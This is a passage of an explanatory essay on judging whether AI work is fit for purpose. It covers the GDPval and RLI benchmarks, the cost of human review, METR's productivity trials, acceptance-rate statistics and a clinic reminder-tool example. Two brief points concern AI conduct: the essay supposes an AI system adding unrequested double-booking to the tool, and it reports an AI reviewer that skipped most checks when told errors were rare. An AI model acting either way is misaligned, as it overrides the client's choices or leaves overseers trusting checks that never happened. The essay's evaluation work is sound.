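| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slide presentations | 3D models, building plans, video, audio, graphics |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | People in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Main question | Which work is better? | Would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
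| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The RLI asks whether work would satisfy a client, while GDPval compares it with a professional's, but this difference can't explain why GPT-5 did so badly on the RLI. Both evaluations give an AI system full credit only for work at least as good as a professional's. And if OpenAI had asked whether GPT-5's work was usable, the model's score on GDPval would have risen, perhaps to about 80%.

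The kind of work probably matters most. AI systems are good at producing text and code, while many RLI projects require them to operate design software and then look at or listen to the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed because they couldn't check their own work in architecture, game development and other visual fields. Their successes were often in writing reports, creating images, editing audio or programming interactive charts. Some of these jobs would fit easily into GDPval.

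Project length seems to matter less. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the RLI. A model can finish in minutes some work that takes a person hours, such as digital art, and still fail at work a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

The two evaluations also treat a single serious fault differently. An excellent animation that stops halfway through fails the whole project, because a client won't accept it. In a ranking, a report with a missing section can still win if the professional's report has a worse problem.

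Someone deciding whether to give a job to an AI system should therefore look for results on similar work and give little weight to either overall score. GDPval is more useful to a company that needs a sales presentation, and the RLI is more useful to one that needs a product animation. Even then, the results apply only if the job resembles the benchmark's tasks in other ways.

### No questions, tidy briefs and no follow-up

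Real clients answer questions from the people they hire, look at drafts and ask for changes. GDPval gives a model one request and takes whatever it returns, and the RLI leaves out projects that need contact with the client. This could understate what AI systems can do, because a client might have accepted a rejected floor plan after one correction, or overstate it, because neither benchmark tests whether they can find out what a client wants.

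Much of the work of specifying the tasks was done before the AI systems started. GDPval's tasks went through five human reviews on average, and experts revised them along the way. Graders later considered 89% of them well specified. For the RLI, the professional who had finished each job supplied the brief, and the researchers followed up when something was missing. Having done the job, the professional knew which details mattered, which clients rarely know at the start.

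To test the effect of less detailed requests, OpenAI shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as scores on GDPval and the RLI rise. But they warn that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI systems could do a whole job without people.

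Both evaluations also judge only the delivered work and don't measure its later effects. One RLI brief is for a one-minute animated advertisement that explains how a tree-care company works and builds trust in it. Evaluators can judge whether the animation is smooth and matches the voiceover, but not whether it would make anyone trust the company or hire it. They also have to imagine a reasonable client, who may not share the real client's tastes or know about a rival company with a very similar advertisement.

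Larger samples don't solve this problem. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text tasks. They had enough data to track AI performance across many kinds of work, and found that it improved broadly and continuously rather than in sudden jumps. But the evaluations still record workers' opinions of the output rather than what it achieved.

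### Polished work that leaves the job undone

People use appearance as a clue to quality because a colleague who hands over a neat, well-organised report has usually put some thought into it. AI systems weaken this clue because they can make a document look finished whether or not its content is good.

An RLI project from 2026 shows that work can look good without meeting the client's need. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The pictures were supposed to show a 3D model of the design, so that the client could see it before building it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety points out that a judge has to open the 3D model to discover this. The center's automated judge, which often failed at such checks, accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's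 projects, while people accepted 6.3%.

GDPval offers some less direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher overall than GPT-5. Graders especially liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 14% of comparisons on plain text, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slide presentations. Good formatting may have helped it win, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that different occupations use different formats, so the tasks also differed. Formatting can also be part of what the client needs, since a presentation with text running off the slide is hard to use.

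When polished work has hidden faults, somebody else has to find and repair them. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much this costs. Let *H* be the time a professional needs to do the task alone, *M* the time the model needs, *R* the time a professional needs to review the model's work, and *w* the probability that the work is good enough. If the professional redoes the task whenever it isn't, the average total is

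*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, while GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, or about 90 times less. But reviewing the model's output took a professional another 109 minutes on average, and only 39% of outputs were good enough. If a professional reviews every output and redoes the ones that fall short, the average total comes to 360 minutes per task, which is only 1.12 times faster than doing the work without the model.

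| Model | Work good enough | Speed compared with a professional, without review | Speed with review and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

The professional would have finished sooner working alone than with GPT-4o. At these review times, a model has to get the work right in about 28% of cases to save any time. If GPT-5.5 works as fast as GPT-5 and its work is good enough 84.9% of the time, the same formula gives a total of about 175 minutes, which is 2.3 times faster than working alone. Almost two thirds of that time would be spent on review.

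The formula leaves out the time needed to review human work and assumes that a professional repairs bad work by starting again. Both choices bias the result against the AI system. The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. Someone who requests a document from an AI system may forward it without review, which saves their own time but uses up a colleague's. Suppose the clinic's manager asks for a report on missed appointments and gets twenty polished pages in five minutes. If a receptionist then spends two hours finding out that half the figures count cancelled appointments as missed, the manager may still remember the report as a success.

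### Do people know whether AI has helped them?

The manager didn't do the receptionist's checking, so the mistake is understandable. People can also misjudge how much AI helps with their own work. METR, which later compared test results with maintainers' decisions, studied this in a randomised trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on established projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

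Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been small. But even a 2% slowdown would mean the developers were wrong about whether AI had helped.

METR had problems when it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once (METR, 2026). *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) adds that many developers had come to depend on AI so much that they wouldn't do the tasks without it.

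In the raw results, ten developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were about 4% faster, which could be due to chance. Bowley objects to people who quote the 18% as the new finding, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement. The true gain could well be larger, because the experiment loses the developers who benefit most from AI if they refuse to work without it.

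METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, given how much the tools had improved. But METR bases this view partly on conversations with the participants, and the original trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about their own speed.

The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools and people who knew their projects extremely well, and a company can't use it to predict how today's agents will perform. The gap between believed and measured time savings is more lasting, because it concerns people as well as tools. A newer agent that works alone for an hour may save far more time, but the person using it still has to estimate how long the work would have taken otherwise, with little to compare it with. A company needs more than its staff's estimates to know whether AI saves time.

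Even a measured time saving may not benefit the client. Becker and colleagues measured how long developers took to finish tasks, but not whether the users of their software were better off.

### When is a client's acceptance enough?

A client's acceptance is good evidence that the work meets their need if they can see, hear or try everything that matters when it arrives. Someone who wants the vocals removed from a song can listen to the result and tell whether they are gone. A company that wants a logo its owners like can ask them. A real client's decision to pay for the work and use it is also stronger evidence than an evaluator's guess about an imaginary client.

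A client's approval is weaker evidence when important faults are hidden. The client with the bathroom might have happily accepted GPT-5.5's picture and discovered the problem only when a builder asked for the model. The remedy here is a better inspection, before the bathroom is built, by someone who can open and understand the files.

Inspecting the work is not enough when the client needs it to produce a later result. The tree-care company wants customers, and its opinion of the advertisement is only a prediction that they will come. The clinic can like its report on missed appointments, follow every recommendation and still find that patients don't turn up. In such cases, someone has to count the customers or missed appointments and compare the numbers with what would probably have happened anyway. The same applies when a company buys an AI system to save time. It has to measure the total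 time, including the hours that colleagues spend checking and fixing the output.

Outcomes also need measuring when the work affects people other than the client. A landlord may be satisfied with a floor plan that a tenant in a wheelchair can't use. The landlord's acceptance is good evidence that the plan meets the landlord's need, but almost no evidence that it meets the tenant's.

Rare disasters are the hardest case, because a client may accept many pieces of work before one occurs. If about 3% of GPT-5's losing work was catastrophic, that was at most about 2% of all its work, or one piece in fifty. Suppose an AI system saves a company $200 on each of fifty jobs, but one job contains a mistake that costs $20,000. The company was right to approve the other forty-nine, but it has still lost $10,000 overall.

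## How should an assessment of fitness for purpose be designed?

The tree-care company needs a count of new customers and the clinic needs a count of missed appointments, so one standard test can't serve both. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organisation's own objectives.

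An assessment of fitness for purpose needs *construct validity*, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper recommends starting with a precise definition of what is to be measured that also states what is excluded.

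### Write down the purpose and how success would show

The clinic's manager might write: "Patients miss fewer appointments, with no extra work for receptionists and no group of patients worse off." The clinic then has to decide what counts as a missed appointment. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) counted cancellations with less than two days' notice as missed appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich, because staff often can't refill the slot in time.

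The count also needs checking. McMahon and colleagues used booking records to work out who had missed an appointment. Their first method scored only 59.0% for agreement with records they had collected by hand, so they revised it until it scored 99.7%. A clinic that skips this check could mistake a change in record-keeping for a change in attendance.

The purpose of the clinic's messages is for patients to come, so the assessment should count how many do, even though messages delivered or replies received are easier to count. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) distinguishes "little e", people's engagement with a messaging system, from "Big E", the health behaviour it is meant to change. Replies are a measure of "little e", though they can help the clinic find faults.

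### Turn needs and assumptions into criteria

To list the stakeholders, the team can ask who would notice if the tool worked badly. Patients, receptionists and doctors would, and so would anyone who now has a patient's old phone number. Their interests can conflict. For example, some clinics handle missed appointments by double-booking a slot when a model predicts that one patient won't come, so somebody has to wait if both do. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* explains that such systems can put Black patients at a disadvantage, because the models may predict that they are less likely to attend. An AI system could add double-booking to the clinic's tool and fill more slots, so the clinic should rule it out in advance if it doesn't want it.

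The team then gives each need and each assumption about the setting its own acceptance criterion. The figures here are examples.

| Need or assumption | Acceptance criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients miss fewer appointments | At most one in ten missed over three months, and fewer than among patients without the tool | Trial in use |
| The tool has a number the patient uses | At least 95 of 100 randomly chosen numbers reach the patient | Calls by a receptionist |
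| Patients read the messages | At least 45 of 50 patients asked remember the message | Questions at the front desk |
| Receptionists get no extra work | Correcting numbers takes no more time than phoning patients did | Time log for two weeks |
| No group is worse off | Missed appointments don't rise in any age or language group | Trial results for each group |

*Measurement Without Validity (2026)* distinguishes *content validity* (whether an evaluation covers everything it claims to measure) from *predictive validity* (whether its score predicts performance in real use). The team can check content validity now by looking for any stakeholder whose needs are not covered by a row. Predictive validity can be checked only after the trial, when the team can see whether the tools that passed the earlier checks also reduced missed appointments.

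### Hold back some checks and review the work blind

The AI system can run most of the automated tests, but the receptionists should keep some test cases hidden from it. They might choose thirty awkward cases from real records, such as a family that shares one phone or a patient with two appointments on the same day, and change the personal details. If the team shows the system one of these cases to help it repair a fault, a receptionist should write a replacement.

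People who didn't build the tool should then review a random sample of its work, mixed with work by people and with any signs of authorship removed. Hiding authorship matters because the question "Would you accept this work?" calls for judgement. In medicine, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that when yes-or-no outcomes depended on judgement, trials whose assessors knew which patients had received the treatment produced odds ratios about 36% more favourable to it. There was almost no difference when researchers combined objective and subjective outcomes.

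Reviewers also shouldn't know whether the work passed its tests. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Human reviewers may behave differently, but hiding the test results has no downside.

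### Three acceptance rates

One tool provides too little data to show how far the clinic can trust a passed check. Suppose the clinic belongs to a group that has asked the AI system for 100 changes to its software. Of these, 80 pass the automated checks, and blind reviewers accept 44 of those 80. The reviewers also accept 40 of 50 reference solutions that the clinics already use.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
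|---|---|---|
| How many of the AI system's changes pass both the checks and the review? | 44 ÷ 100 | 44% |
| If a change has passed the checks, how likely is a reviewer to accept it? | 44 ÷ 80 | 55% |
| How does the AI system's overall rate compare with the rate for human work already in use? | (44 ÷ 100) ÷ (40 ÷ 50) | 55% |

The last two answers match only because the pass rate on the automated checks and the reviewers' acceptance rate for human work both happen to be 80%. A manager deciding whether to install a change that has passed its checks needs the 55% in the middle row, while one estimating how many usable changes the next 100 requests will produce needs the 44%. The adjusted figure, which METR also used, allows for reviewers who reject some work that is good enough in practice.

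The adjustment treats all 50 reference solutions as good, so every rejection of one counts as a reviewer's mistake. It also assumes that reviewers reject good AI work just as often and never accept bad work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* gives a more general correction for AI judges, which works equally well for people:

true rate = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

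Sensitivity is the share of good work that reviewers accept, and specificity is the share of bad work that they reject. If sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 100%, the estimated share of good changes among the 80 that passed is 0.55 ÷ 0.80, or about 69%. That is 55 good changes out of the original 100, the same as the adjusted figure. If reviewers accept one bad change in ten, the estimate falls to 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or 64%, which is about 51 good changes. The group can estimate specificity by adding some changes with known faults to the sample.

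### How precise are the rates?

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on the items in a test from performance on the wider population of similar items. Reviewers accepted exactly 55% of these 80 changes, but the group wants to know about future ones. The usual 95% interval for that is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 80, this gives 55% plus or minus 11 points, or roughly 44% to 66%.

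This formula works badly for small samples. If reviewers accepted 20 changes out of 20, it would give 100% plus or minus nothing. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

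For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. For 44 out of 80, where the choice of interval hardly matters, it is 44% to 65%. The adjusted 55% is less certain, with an interval of about 42% to 71%, because chance affects the reviews of both the AI work and the human work.

A team that wants a margin of 10 points needs about 96 reviews when the rate is near 50%, and a margin of 5 points takes about 384. These numbers assume that the changes are independent. If the 80 changes consist of ten to each of eight tools, a fault in one tool may spoil several of them. With a correlation of 0.2 between changes to the same tool, the 80 reviews are worth only

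80 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 29

independent ones, and the margin grows to 18 points. It is therefore better to review a few changes to many tools.

The team should choose changes at random, because reviewers who pick whatever looks suspicious will find a higher rate of faults than the work as a whole contains. The team can still divide the changes into groups first and sample at random within each one. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, did this with AI answers, grouping them by how confident the model was and weighting the results by group size. This works even if the model's confidence is misleading. With 200 human checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more checks, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

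### When reviewers disagree

Two people should judge some of the same changes separately before they discuss them. Some disagreements will disappear when one reviewer points out something the other missed. Others will come from a vague criterion, which the team should rewrite before continuing. But a receptionist may reject a change that adds ten minutes of typing a day while a doctor is happy with it, and both may be right about their own needs. The team should report disagreements like this by role, since a majority vote would hide them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth? (2026)* notes that variation between people's judgements isn't necessarily noise that should be removed.

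One strict reviewer can lower every figure, so several people should share the reviewing, and each should see both AI and human changes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling (2026)* found that accounting for reviewers' individual habits increased the number of reviewers needed, from 9 to 20 per item in one set of ratings. The clinics can't assign that many people to every change. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings (2026)* suggests assigning extra reviewers to the items most likely to cause disagreement.

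### Review some of the failures

The overall figure of 44% is correct only if reviewers would have rejected all 20 changes that failed the automated checks. If they would have accepted all 20, the correct figure would be 64%.

Suppose reviewers look at ten of the failures, chosen at random, and accept two. The best estimate is then that they would accept four of all 20, which raises overall acceptance to 48% and the adjusted rate to 60%. By the same estimate, the checks wrongly reject about 4 of every 48 acceptable changes, or 8%. These estimates are very uncertain because the Wilson interval for two out of ten runs from 6% to 51%. With only 20 failures, the group might as well review them all. If one test causes most of the false rejections, correcting it will help every later change.

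### Try it in use and measure the outcome

The group's review shows whether people would accept the AI system's work, but only a trial in use can show whether the reminder tool reduces missed appointments. Attendance can change with the season, so a comparison with last year could mislead. During the trial, patients chosen at random can get reminders while the rest continue without them.

The Zurich study shows how a promising tool can fail at this stage. McMahon and colleagues' model predicted better than chance which patients would miss MRI scans. For 13 months, they compared its predictions with what happened, without acting on them. A staff member then phoned high-risk patients. Patients missed 21.9% of 274 appointments in the group chosen for calls and 22.0% of 460 in the group without calls.

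Only 158 of the 274 calls reached the patient. Those patients missed 18.4% of their appointments, compared with 26.7% for those who didn't answer, but this doesn't show that the calls helped, because people who answer the phone may be more likely to turn up anyway. The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect, since the true reduction could have been as large as six percentage points.

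To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. The clinic hopes to go from one missed appointment in six to one in ten, a 40% reduction, which takes about 400 patients per group. But Flagel cites a trial of 158,669 appointments in which text messages to patients selected by a model reduced missed appointments by only 9%. To detect an effect that small, the clinic would need about 9,300 patients per group. If it has 1,200 appointments a month, each for a different patient, a three-month trial gives it 1,800 per group. That is plenty to test its own criterion but far too few to detect a 9% reduction.

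If the tool misses its target, the other criteria help explain why. The clinic needs better records if the phone numbers are wrong, but it may need evening appointments if patients read the messages and still don't come.

### How much checking is enough?

*Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains a rule that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed for factories. A company should inspect every part if the share of faulty parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a faulty one through. Otherwise it should inspect none. One television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit to avoid a $30 repair. Testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty, and the actual rate was 0.015%.

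Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every fault, but reviewers of AI work miss some. Let *k* be the cost of a check, *q* the probability that the work is faulty, *d* the probability that the check finds the fault, and *H* the harm if it doesn't, less the cost of an early repair. The expected cost is

*k* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *H*

Suppose the clinic asks the AI system to make a staff-room chart of last week's missed appointments and to change the rule for who gets reminders about urgent scans. Each piece of work has a 10% chance of containing a fault. A faulty chart costs $20, and a faulty scan rule costs $100,000.

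| Type of check | Cost | Faults found | Expected cost: chart | Expected cost: scan rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $2 | $10,000 |
| Quick look | $5 | 60% | $5.80 | $4,005 |
| Full review | $50 | 90% | $50.20 | $1,050 |
| Full review and a trial on copied patient records | $400 | 98% | $400.04 | $600 |

The clinic should put up the chart without a formal check and give the scan rule the most thorough check. Even with that check, one in 500 such changes would go into use with a fault. The clinic may decide that no sum of money makes up for a missed scan, and set a maximum failure rate instead.

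A long run of good work can justify less checking. As Lijo explains, to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below *r*, a team needs about 3 ÷ *r* reviews in a row without a fault, or about 300 for a rate of 1%. For the scan rule, skipping even the $50 review makes sense only if fewer than about one change in 1,800 is faulty. Establishing that would take about 5,400 clean reviews, and the clinic will probably never make that many changes.

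These estimates apply only while the fault rate is stable. Papadakis stresses that Deming's rule relies on continuous monitoring, and describes factories that had to keep inspecting everything. A clinic that stops routine reviews should therefore still make spot checks, and restart its count whenever the AI model changes.

### What if checking costs more than the AI saves?

A manager could object that this procedure takes longer than building the tool. Suppose the AI system saved 40 hours of programming, worth $2,400, and the assessment takes 80 hours of staff time, worth $3,200. The clinic would then spend $800 more on checking than it saved on programming.

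But the clinic wanted the tool in order to fill appointments. If missed appointments fall from 200 a month to 120, and each appointment kept is worth $60, the clinic gains $4,800 a month and recovers the cost of the assessment in about three weeks. If missed appointments don't fall, the assessment stops the clinic from relying on a tool that doesn't work. A human programmer could also have trusted the primary phone field, so most of these checks would be needed whoever wrote the tool.

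The objection is stronger for routine work, where each piece is worth little and a person has to review it. Lijo calculates from GDPval's review times that GPT-5 could make professionals at most 3.6 times faster, even if all its work were perfect. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, likewise concludes that AI isn't worth using when checking an answer takes nearly as much effort as working it out. In that case, people should do the work themselves unless the stakes are low enough to skip the review.

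A team can sometimes reduce how much of the work people need to check. Ahuja tested AI systems on tasks from financial services, such as extracting terms from fund documents. A person had to review everything when the systems gave only answers. Requiring the systems to also cite a source for each answer and state their confidence let reviewers concentrate on the least certain answers and check only 49% of the output. The remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups, so a team would still need to test this on its own work before relying on it.
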